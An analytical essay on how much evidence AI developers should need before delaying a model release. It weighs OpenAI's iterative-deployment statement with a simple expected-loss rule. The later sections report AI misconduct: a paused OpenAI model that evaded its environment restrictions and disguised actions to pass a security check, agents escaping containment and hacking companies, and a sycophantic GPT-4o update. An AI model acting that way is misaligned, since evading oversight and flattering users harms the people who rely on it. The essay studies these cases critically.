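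Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic made a model of the same class publicly available, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported. (Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, later spoke of holding Mythos back for four months, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. He may have been counting from before the announcement.)

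Gary Marcus wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the Mythos announcement looked like a second false alarm. He pointed out that Amodei and Clark had both signed the GPT-2 announcement and accused them of repeating the same strategy for seven years: "Scare, hype, release." He also noted that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the Mythos announcement, and that the world had not ended.

Marcus has a fair point about incentives and about forecasters with a poor record. The GPT-2 episode would be a good reason for doubt if Anthropic had offered only samples and a list of imagined misuses, but it had much more evidence. The Decoder reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos produced working attacks 181 times, while Anthropic's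 previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous is a great way to create buzz, but he expected that the caution was warranted this time.

Outsiders could check some of this. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had early access and found that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But the test systems had far weaker defences than real ones. Security specialists disagreed about the danger. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Mythos "a big deal" but not the end of the world. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at the Georgia Institute of Technology, said many of his colleagues had expected something like it.

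The comparison also leaves out what each company could do with the extra time. Once Anthropic's partners repair a flaw, no attacker can exploit it, whichever model they use, so a delay of a few months can permanently reduce the danger. OpenAI had no equivalent fix for convincing text.

The two companies' releases also differed in how freely people could use the models. OpenAI released the full GPT-2's weights without restrictions in November 2019, and the lack of obvious harm since then is reasonable evidence that it wasn't very dangerous. Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic opened to general users, came with unusually strict limits on its use, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Mythos caused no obvious harm during the two months when only selected organisations could use it, but that is much weaker evidence about what would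 have happened if Anthropic had given it to everyone in April.

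## Does the statement demand clear evidence of danger before caution?

OpenAI did not write that it needs clear evidence of danger before it will be cautious, and in places it wrote nearly the opposite. But it did not say what standard of evidence would justify holding a model back, and its discussion of models that might be too risky to release was mostly about ways to release them. Brundage had reason to see a default in favour of release, but the "overwhelming evidence" and "imminent dangers" in his description were his own inference.

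A burden of proof determines who must produce evidence, how strong it must be, and what happens if nobody has it. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must produce very strong evidence, and the accused goes free without it. With a new medicine, the manufacturer must show that the drug is safe and effective before it can be sold. Brundage complained that OpenAI seemed to treat a new model like the accused. People worried about the model would have to prove it was dangerous, and the company would "just keep shipping" if they couldn't.

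### Who has to produce the evidence

In the statement, OpenAI takes on most of the work of looking for danger. It says it builds its tests around particular threats, runs them throughout training and deployment, and brings in outside red teams. These practices don't require a worried employee to prove that a danger exists.

A company can run every test and still leave the burden of proof with the people who want to wait. The burden falls on whichever side loses when the results are inconclusive, and OpenAI didn't say which side that is. Its only example of a decision on inconclusive evidence is GPT-2. In February 2019 nobody had shown that the model was dangerous or that it was safe. OpenAI waited, and six years later it described the waiting as outsized caution. The statement offered no evidence that the caution had been disproportionate at the time. Brundage asked for that evidence in his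 thread, though he accepted that an immediate release would probably have been fine.

The burden of proof matters more when one side holds most of the information. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on advanced AI by more than 100 experts, pointed out that developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how a model did on internal tests. Outsiders often know none of this, and they can't easily repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If outsiders had to prove that a model was dangerous, they would need the developer's help.

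OpenAI's statement borrows defence in depth from industries that often require operators to show that their systems are safe, but it does not adopt that requirement. Bengio and colleagues noted that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical thresholds for reliability, which nobody can yet guarantee for AI. Operators may also have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting.

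AI companies have sometimes taken precautions on much less than proof of danger. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### How strong the evidence must be

The phrase "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" is the best support for Brundage. If a developer should match its caution to how powerful a system appears, a danger must be visible before it justifies caution. Appearances are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release. However, OpenAI was describing how people behave if they expect AGI to arrive in a jump, and it didn't write that caution should never exceed apparent power.

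OpenAI also wrote that it learns from iterative deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". Robert Trager, the Oxford researcher, told Nolan that the company seemed to be saying it would rely on testing instead of mathematical proof that a system was safe. He thought it strange to give up a tool when "it makes sense to rely on all the tools that we have". The word "just" leaves some room for theory, but an argument about a system that doesn't exist yet must be partly theoretical, and a company that discounts such arguments will find it harder to take unprecedented dangers seriously.

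Other passages count against the charge. OpenAI wrote, "The best time to act is before risks fully materialize." It also said it aims to develop mitigations early, even for risks that aren't causing harm and are far from deployment. This qualifies its earlier remark that it would start mitigating risks as harmful effects "begin to surface", which might suggest waiting for a first sign. If OpenAI can't observe a dangerous behaviour in the real world, it looks for ways to produce the behaviour safely in a test, so it isn't waiting for dangers to become imminent.

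OpenAI was also cautious about assuming "alignment by default", the idea that ordinary training will produce systems that do what people want. It called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. By that reasoning, the absence of safety problems in this year's model is only limited evidence that next year's will be safe. Brundage could have cited this passage to support his argument.

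However, most of the early work OpenAI promised was mitigation, such as developing tests, training methods and monitoring. Brundage's charge was about release, and a developer can begin work on a safeguard two years ahead and still release the model on schedule when the safeguard isn't ready.

The statement contains no standard of evidence for when to be cautious. OpenAI came closest when it wrote that it mitigates each risk "according to its impact and how much we can affect it today". That covers how bad a harm would be and whether the company can do anything about it, but not how likely the harm is or how sure the company must be. OpenAI referred readers to its Preparedness Framework and the system cards of particular models for its deployment criteria. Readers can't tell from the statement alone whether a 1% chance of serious harm, or even a 50% chance, would delay a release.

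### What happens when the evidence is missing

OpenAI accepted that a model's risks might one day be "unacceptable even relative to benefits". It wrote that it would then work hard to mitigate them "so that the benefits of the model can be realized". In the meantime, it might test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users or constrained environments, or release tools and technologies the AI had developed in place of the AI itself.

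These are real alternatives to "just keep shipping", and the last amounts to withholding the model. But they are all steps towards delivering the model's benefits. OpenAI didn't mention that it might fail to make a model safe enough and have to abandon it. The passage also applies only to a model whose risks OpenAI has already judged unacceptable. A burden of proof is needed for the harder case where the company has tested a model and still doesn't know whether its risks are acceptable.

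When it is unclear whether a model is safe to deploy, the statement's closest guidance is that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". If developers learn about a model mainly by releasing it, a lack of evidence becomes a reason to release. Mowshowitz thought it would be "very strange" to respond to uncertainty about a deployment's safety by embracing it and deploying anyway, particularly if nobody could undo the deployment. He thought iterative deployment worked only if the developer also used it to find out when to stop.

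Internal testing also carries risks. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments. Developers may therefore need some evidence of safety before they run certain tests.

A default in favour of release can be reasonable, and OpenAI had one in the later stages of the GPT-2 release. In February 2019, its default was to withhold the largest model. After OpenAI had spent six months looking for misuse, its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) set out a plan to release that model unless new evidence supported a longer wait. The evidence did not have to be overwhelming. It was sensible to shift the burden of proof as the company learned more, but OpenAI described nothing similar in 2025.

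### A rule for deciding when to wait

How much evidence a developer should demand depends on what it stands to lose by being wrong. A simple rule makes this precise. Let *p* be the chance that releasing a model now will cause serious harm, and *H* the size of that harm. Let *r* be the share of the expected harm that a delay would prevent, and *C* the cost of the delay, in the same units as *H*. The developer should delay when

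p × H × r > C

The rule comes from comparing two expected losses. If the developer releases now, its expected loss is *p* × *H*. If it waits, a fraction 1 − *r* of that loss remains, and waiting adds *C*. Waiting is better when the loss it removes, *p* × *H* × *r*, is greater than *C*.

Suppose the harm would cause a loss of 100 units, and a delay would prevent half of that loss but cause a loss of 1 unit itself. Waiting then has the lower expected loss whenever *p*, the probability of harm, is above 2%. If *p* is 10%, the expected loss is 10 units if the developer releases now and 6 if it waits (5 from the remaining risk and 1 from the delay).

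A 10% chance of harm is not overwhelming evidence. In nine such cases out of ten, an immediate release would have done no harm, and the developer that waited would look overcautious afterwards. A company that follows the rule well should therefore expect several episodes like GPT-2. If it treats each one as a mistake and demands stronger evidence the next time, it will eventually release a harmful model without waiting.

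Under the same rule, it is right to demand strong evidence when the possible harm is small. If the harm were only 3 units and everything else stayed the same, waiting would be the better choice only when the chance of harm was above about 67%. Most software updates carry this kind of small risk, and a company that delayed each one over a faint worry would waste a great deal of time.

The numbers below are invented. Each row after the first changes one of them.

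| Situation | H | r | C | Waiting pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm, cheap delay | 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 2% |
| Minor harm | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 67% |
| The developer can stop the harm after a fifth of it | 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 10% |
| The developer counts only the tenth of the harm it would pay for | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 20% |
| A rival will soon release an equivalent model | 100 | 0.02 | 1 | 50% |
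| The delay is hard to end | 100 | 0.5 | 10 | 20% |

Much of the argument in 2019 was about these quantities. Hugh Zhang thought GPT-2 could do little damage, which implies a low *H*. The Brown University students who copied the model had a low estimate of *r*, because they thought withholding it prevented almost nothing. OpenAI and its critics could have disagreed about either quantity without holding a theory of AGI.

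### Decisions that nobody can reverse

If a developer can withdraw a model at the first sign of trouble, it may prevent most of the harm. This makes *H* smaller and justifies requiring stronger evidence before a delay. In the table, a developer that can withdraw the model after a fifth of the harm has occurred should delay release only if *p* is above 10%, compared with 2% for one that can't withdraw it.

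Releasing a model's weights can't be undone, so a moderate worry could be a good reason to keep the weights private but not to keep the model off a website. OpenAI came close to this point when it mentioned malicious modification of open models, but it didn't say that irreversible releases need stronger evidence of safety.

Releasing a hosted model isn't fully reversible either. Shutting down the service doesn't return the money that fraudsters stole with it or make competitors forget what they learned from it. Mowshowitz also raised the possibility of a system powerful enough to stop its developer from undoing the release.

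Some precautions are also hard to undo. Clark warned of this with laws when he called policy "a ratchet" in the essay Willison quoted. If a restriction is likely to outlast the reason for it, *C* includes the burden of keeping it for years after it is needed. Increasing *C* from 1 to 10 raises the threshold from 2% to 20%. Someone who asks for very little evidence before a company decides to wait until spring can therefore demand much more before a law is passed, without contradiction.

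### What a developer can learn by waiting

A delay is worth more if the developer might learn something that would change its decision. Suppose releasing a model would bring a benefit of 5, with a 10% chance of a harm of 100. Releasing at once gives an average result of 5 − 10, or −5. Never releasing gives 0. Running a perfect test first would lower the result by 1, but the developer could then release the model only if it passes, which happens 90% of the time. The average result is 4.5 − 1, or 3.5, so testing first is the best of the three choices.

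The answer changes if the test is unreliable. Suppose it misses half of the dangerous models, so that 95 models in 100 pass and 5 of those are dangerous. A developer that releases every model that passes gains 4.75 on average and loses 5 to harm and 1 to testing, for a result of −1.25. That is better than releasing at once but worse than not releasing. With such a test, the developer should want more than a clean result before releasing a model. Bengio and colleagues similarly warned that red teaming's failure to identify risks "does not imply that those risks are low", because testers with limited access or time often miss problems.

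Testing is much less useful to a company that would release the model regardless of the results. They might still help the company improve its safeguards, but they can't prevent a bad release.

Some evidence appears only after release, which supports OpenAI's case. Bengio and colleagues described a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same as other models on standard tests. Delaying release to repeat those tests would not have revealed the problem. A trial with a few thousand users might have revealed it while keeping the possible harm small, and OpenAI listed such trials among its options.

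### Who pays for a mistake

The rule's outcome depends on whose losses the developer counts. Many harms from AI fall on people who neither built the model nor chose to use it. Bengio and colleagues gave the example of someone whose likeness appears in sexual images without their consent. The company that supplied the model may pay little or nothing for that harm.

Suppose the company would bear a tenth of the 100-unit harm and the whole cost of a delay. At a 10% chance of harm, its own expected loss is 1 if it releases the model now and 1.5 if it waits, so it releases. The expected loss for everybody together is still 10 if it releases now and 6 if it waits. The company has applied the rule correctly to its own losses, but it has required ten times too much evidence of danger before waiting.

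It may also overestimate *C*. A company that delays for extra tests risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Losing them hurts the company, but they still get a product, so society loses much less. A company can make this error even if it is honest and cares about safety, and none of this shows that OpenAI has made it. But the possibility gives outsiders a reason to want the standard written down, especially since, as Bengio and colleagues noted, there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before a release.

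Competition also gives companies a more respectable reason to keep releasing models. If a rival will publish an equally dangerous model next month, one company's delay may prevent only 2% of the expected harm, and the threshold for delaying rises to 50%. This reason doesn't depend on whether concerns are alarmist, and it would disappear if the companies could agree to wait together.

### The precautionary principle

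The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to shift the burden of proof in favour of safety. In its moderate form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In stronger forms, anyone who wants to do something potentially harmful must first show that it is safe.

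The moderate form fits the decision rule well. It lowers the standard of evidence when *H* is large, and the term "cost-effective" takes *C* into account. OpenAI's remark about acting before risks fully materialise is similar in spirit to this form, at least for mitigation.

The strong form of the principle ignores what is lost by waiting. If releasing the model carries a 10% chance of a harm of 3 units, the expected loss from release is 0.3, while the expected loss from waiting is 1.15. A strict follower of the principle would still wait, because the model hasn't been proven safe. If the model helped doctors find tumours, some patients would suffer from the delay. OpenAI has a fair point here, since benefits that people don't receive are a real loss and are easy to overlook.

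Other critics object to using probabilities at all. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that estimates of the risk from AGI aren't meaningful because there is no past data to calibrate them, and that policymakers should not act on such speculation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes their argument to disagree with it.

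The objection has some force, because anyone can justify any delay by imagining a large enough disaster. If *H* is a million, the threshold falls to 0.0002%, and no one can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented event is above or below that. But a company that refuses to estimate *p* still has to decide, and if it releases the model, it is acting as though *p* were below the threshold. The developer can instead ask whether it is confident that *p* is below 2%, which is often easier than estimating *p*. It can also ask people who want a delay what they would do with the time, because a delay that prevents nothing isn't worth having, however large the imagined disaster.

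### The evidence dilemma

In their review, Bengio and colleagues used the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that AI develops quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious damage. The review makes no specific policy recommendations. It lists OpenAI among its industry reviewers and Brundage among its informal reviewers, so both parties to the GPT-2 dispute had a chance to comment on drafts.

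A careful review of the evidence can quickly go out of date. Bengio and colleagues used research published before December 2025 and judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, meaning AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In September 2026, Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that companies' AI agents had recently escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating.

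The two statements can both be true, since an agent may escape for a while and still be recoverable. But people who wanted real-world evidence of agents doing such things before taking precautions got it from the attacks. Waiting for that evidence caused harm, some of it to the companies that the agents attacked.

The drawbacks of acting early and of waiting vary from case to case, so the dilemma doesn't mean the two are equally risky. A mild, temporary measure against a severe danger needs much less evidence than a sweeping, permanent one. The dilemma also concerns governments, which have to make rules for a whole industry, often without access to its information. OpenAI knows far more about its own models and can reverse its own delays, so it has less excuse for waiting until the evidence is conclusive.

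### How much evidence should policy require?

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for a high standard. The seventeen researchers wrote it during the debate over SB-1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the most powerful models, which the governor vetoed the same month. They held that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because otherwise a major law might do more harm than good. They recommended studying marginal risk, the extra danger AI poses beyond that of existing technology. For example, a researcher might measure how much more a chatbot helps a scammer than a search engine does.

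Rather than wait, Bommasani and colleagues called for more transparency from developers, tests for dangerous abilities before release, and a system of early warning "as soon as possible". They also proposed a blueprint that would set out in advance how to respond to possible discoveries. People who disagree about whether AI will ever help terrorists could still agree now on what to do if a test shows that it can. If a company used the same method for releases, it would have to name its standard of evidence before it knew what the evidence showed, and nobody could raise the standard later to suit a launch date.

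They set a high standard of evidence for commitments that are hard to undo. A delay of some months is a much smaller commitment, so their argument gives little support for demanding overwhelming evidence before agreeing to a delay.

In reply, Casper and colleagues agreed that evidence is indispensable, but argued that the evidence available at any time is biased towards some risks and away from others. One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on how it happened. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. A safe record can mislead too. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth.

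They also compared calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' long campaigns to delay regulation. They criticised Bommasani and colleagues for not disclosing in the article that five of them had ties to AI companies. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but didn't name them. Conflicts of interest are worth knowing about, but the comparison is weaker than it looks, because tobacco companies used doubt to obscure harm that researchers had already documented, while the uncertainty about many of the gravest AI risks is genuine. An argument for caution about new laws can also be sound even if companies like it.

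The more useful part of their paper distinguishes two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accepted that poor understanding of a risk can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. They argued the reverse for process rules, because requirements to assess risks, report incidents or register large models produce the missing evidence. They listed fifteen such measures and thought the burden on developers would be fairly light, since the leading companies had already promised to take some of them.

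Their distinction also applies to a company's release decisions. An employee who wants to cancel a model for good is asking for something substantive and should have a strong case. One who wants eight more weeks to test it is asking for time to gather evidence, so it makes little sense to refuse because the evidence isn't there yet. OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 was mostly of this second kind, though in February 2019 it had not yet said how or when the delay would end.

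The answer also depends on what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that sound policy draws on predictions as well as observed harms, using simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience. By this definition, OpenAI had evidence in 2019. It had built a generator of fake reviews and seen it work, though no shopper was known to have read one. Casper and colleagues, citing the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describe a similar case in research on the ozone layer. Scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and their prediction prompted people to look for it.

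## If AI progress is gradual, does releasing models make the next one safer?

Gradual progress lets a developer learn from one model how to make the next one safer, but that doesn't mean the developer has to release the model to the public. OpenAI's experience since 2025 is good evidence that real use exposes faults that tests miss, but weaker evidence for public release. In one of the two best-documented cases, the users were OpenAI's own staff, and in the other, some testers had sensed before the launch that something was wrong.

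In its 2025 statement, OpenAI argued from gradual progress to iterative deployment in two sentences, but the argument needs at least four more assumptions. Lessons from one model have to apply to the next. People have to be able to recover from any harm along the way. Public use has to teach the developer things that testing with a restricted group can't, and safeguards have to improve as fast as the models do. OpenAI partly qualified the first assumption when it called earlier insights "not definitive" for later systems, but it didn't discuss how much its argument depended on any of the four.

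### What wide use can reveal

OpenAI's approach makes the most sense for harms that are rare or that come from uses nobody planned. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in a million each week. A week-long trial with 10,000 people would have only about a 1% chance of producing even one case. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Among that many users, the same fault would harm about 500 people in the first week, and somebody would probably notice.

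Releasing models in steps also gives other people time to prepare. OpenAI called the steady increase in models' usefulness "an advantage for safety" because the world could get to know each improvement as it came. A bank that sees clumsy machine-written scams one year can train its staff before fluent ones arrive the next. If every developer had kept its models private for five years and then released the latest, the first machine-written scams the bank saw would have been fluent. Long secrecy can therefore create the sudden jump that a cautious developer wants to avoid, and in the meantime only the developer's staff and partners would learn from the models.

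That is a strong argument for releasing models eventually and for not leaving huge gaps between them, but it doesn't show how long each step should last. For example, a bank that needs a year to retrain its staff gains little from a new model every six weeks.

### Do the lessons carry over?

Robert Trager, the Oxford researcher, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI could always work this way, since some of its new systems might differ greatly from anything it had deployed before. He was also unconvinced that each system would have much the same impact as the last.

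Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had already made several jumps. His list of plausible cases included GPT-3, GPT-4, o1 (an early chain-of-thought model) and Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. He still supported iterative deployment "at the current margins", with proper precautions. But he worried about thresholds between models, where existing safeguards stop working or no longer match the danger. He thought it quite likely that safeguards would fail just as failure became more dangerous, because greater ability would contribute to both.

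Gradual progress can be enough to cross a threshold like this. A lock that takes burglars more than ten minutes to open may be enough on a street with a patrol every ten minutes. If burglars get faster by a few seconds a month, the lock will stop every break-in until the month they can open it between patrols. Timing the failed attempts would give warning of this, while counting break-ins would not. Similarly, what a developer learns from deployment depends on whether it measures how close its safeguards are to failing, as well as how often they have failed.

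OpenAI has since described its progress in ways that make it harder to rely on lessons from earlier models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that the systems of the next few years were likely to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude", in an essay that skybrian excerpted in *An alien mind* on the discussion site Tildes. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* referred to "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". A developer that expects new complexity at every level has less reason to assume that last year's safeguards will be adequate, even though neither remark predicts that AGI will arrive in a single leap.

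### Continuous progress can be fast

People who study how quickly advanced AI might transform the world call the transition "takeoff". According to AI Impacts, a project that researches such questions, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow takeoff" for a transition lasting decades or centuries. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano instead proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

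Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year. The world economy currently grows by roughly 3% a year, and at that rate it takes about 23 years to double. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be faster than the world economy has ever grown, and soon afterward output could double in a single year.

Christiano reasoned that people can usually build a weaker version of a technology before the strong one, and that weaker AI would already change the world a great deal. OpenAI adopted a similar view in 2025. But the gradual view implies that AI has large effects earlier than on the sudden view, which is why one part of his essay, reproduced in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, is headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, took the other side. Christiano wasn't certain of the gradual view. According to *Yudkowsky Contra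 Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Fast progress is a problem for iterative deployment because developers need time to respond to what they learn. Suppose models can now complete one-hour tasks on their own, and that this length doubles every four months. Users discover a new kind of misuse, and a defence takes twelve months to develop and install. By then the task length has doubled three times, so a defence designed for models that can complete one-hour tasks has to work against models that can complete eight-hour tasks.

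More frequent releases don't solve this, because the time it takes to respond matters as much as the size of the steps. With a new model every month, each would be only about a fifth more capable than the last. That is the kind of small step Trager recommended, but the defence would still arrive eight times too late.

| Time needed to respond | Growth if capability doubles every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
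|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 8 times | 64 times |

A developer can often change its own product within days or weeks, so it may be able to keep up even when progress is fast. Schools, courts and legislatures usually need a year or more, so OpenAI's argument about time to adapt is weakest for them.

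AI may also shorten the doubling time by speeding up AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher was higher in mid-August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. People still set the priorities and decided whether to deploy a system.

### From under 1% to 63% in four months

Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 test give some idea of how fast measured progress can be. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced the test as a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. People could solve all of the games, but the best AI model scored 0.50% at the launch in March 2026, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026).

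In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own way of preserving the model's reasoning between moves.

With OpenAI's setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the test's levels. This surprised the test's designers, who had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than a person, even in games it could finish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* called the model "a noticeable step-function change" but did not claim that it was AGI.

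This doesn't prove that the underlying progress was discontinuous, because steady improvement can produce a sudden rise in a score. Suppose a game requires 20 correct decisions in a row. A model that gets each decision right 80% of the time will finish about 1% of games. At 90% it will finish 12%, at 95% it will finish 36%, and at 98% it will finish 67%. (The real scoring is more complicated, but ARC Prize did notice that models tended either to grasp a game and play it efficiently or not to grasp it at all.)

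The choice of test matters too. ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model in December 2025 scored 37.6% on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, so progress looked well advanced on that test when it had barely begun on the next. The setup also affects the results. In August, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted that general-purpose settings available to every customer were fair to use. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* took this as a concession that an earlier OpenAI model's official score had been too low. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, which real work often lacks.

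For a company planning its safeguards, however, it may not matter much whether the curve had a break in it, because somebody who looked at the scores in May would have had little idea of what a model could do in September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra was also the first model the company judged to have reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability, and it needed stronger safeguards as a result. By that autumn OpenAI no longer assumed that safeguards would keep up. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by developers and government intervention to ensure that "safety keeps pace with capabilities".

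### Who is at risk while the developer learns?

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that gradual rollouts may leave harmful capabilities and behaviours "exposed to the real world before being fully mitigated". In the example of a fault that harms one user in a million, the company discovers the fault because it harms 500 people in the first week. It can then repair the model for everyone else, but those 500 never agreed to take part in a safety experiment.

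Whether a harm is recoverable depends on who has to recover from it. Mowshowitz accepted bolder releases of hosted models than of open weights because a hosted model can be withdrawn. But withdrawal does not help people the model has already harmed, or undo the release's effects on other developers. Those developers may train their own models on the withdrawn model's output, and Mowshowitz pointed out that if everyone gets into the habit of releasing models as soon as they are ready, the habit will affect later decisions too.

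Restricted testing is safer than public release only if the restrictions hold. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI acknowledged that during internal security tests its models had compromised systems at Hugging Face, which had no part in the tests. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to see what the models could do.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

About seven weeks after publishing the 2025 statement, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gave an unusually frank explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

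The problem came from the final part of training, in which the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy.

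The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the company's launch checks did not test for it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of its good results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

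The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night the company changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Much of this supports the case for learning by deployment. Within days, wide use exposed a fault that the formal tests had missed, and OpenAI could reverse the update because it hosted the model. The company then added tests for sycophancy and decided that behavioural problems could block a launch even without firm measurements. It also realised how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it might not have learned from its own testers.

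But OpenAI didn't need millions of users to know that sycophancy was bad. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its written rules for model behaviour already had a section against it. A test based on that section could have caught the fault before release. Deployment also teaches a developer little if the developer measures the wrong thing, and the trial with real users wasn't much help because people can like an answer that is bad for them.

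The case also complicates Trager's advice. The update was one of a series to a familiar model, and OpenAI thought it too subtle to announce. OpenAI quickly reversed it, which shows why frequent, modest releases are attractive, but several modest changes had combined into a large one. OpenAI concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Waiting a week or two to look into the testers' doubts would have done little harm, and under the decision rule, weak evidence is enough to justify such a delay.

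### The model that OpenAI paused in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes what the company learned from a model it had not released to the public. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods, and about two months earlier had announced that it disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A limited number of people inside the company used the model under monitoring, and it behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations hadn't captured.

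The model sometimes got around the restrictions on its working environment. Once, after OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, it published them on an outside website, following a public contest's conflicting instructions. In another task, it disguised its actions to get past an automated security check, and openly gave that as its reason.

Earlier models had usually given up at restrictions like this, but the new one kept trying until it found a weakness, which took about an hour in the contest case. This resembles the thresholds Mowshowitz had described. The restriction had worked partly because previous models weren't persistent enough to defeat it, so their good record gave little warning. OpenAI's controls also checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of acceptable steps that led to an unacceptable result.

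OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained the new model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can stop it, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing.

Staff then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention since. These results are encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI tested its own safeguards and a model may not misbehave the same way when someone replays a situation.

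OpenAI wrote that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It showed that use on real work can reveal what a fixed set of tests misses, and that a developer can turn the discovery into better tests fairly quickly. But no customer had used the model, so the episode provides no evidence that the public had to be involved. If anything, it supports a long internal trial before release.

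OpenAI also could not completely undo the consequences. It quickly withdrew the results the model had published, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. One of them was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which a company was testing on the same contest. The leak did no obvious harm because the method was only a way of training a small language model in fewer steps, but OpenAI would have been equally unable to recall something dangerous.

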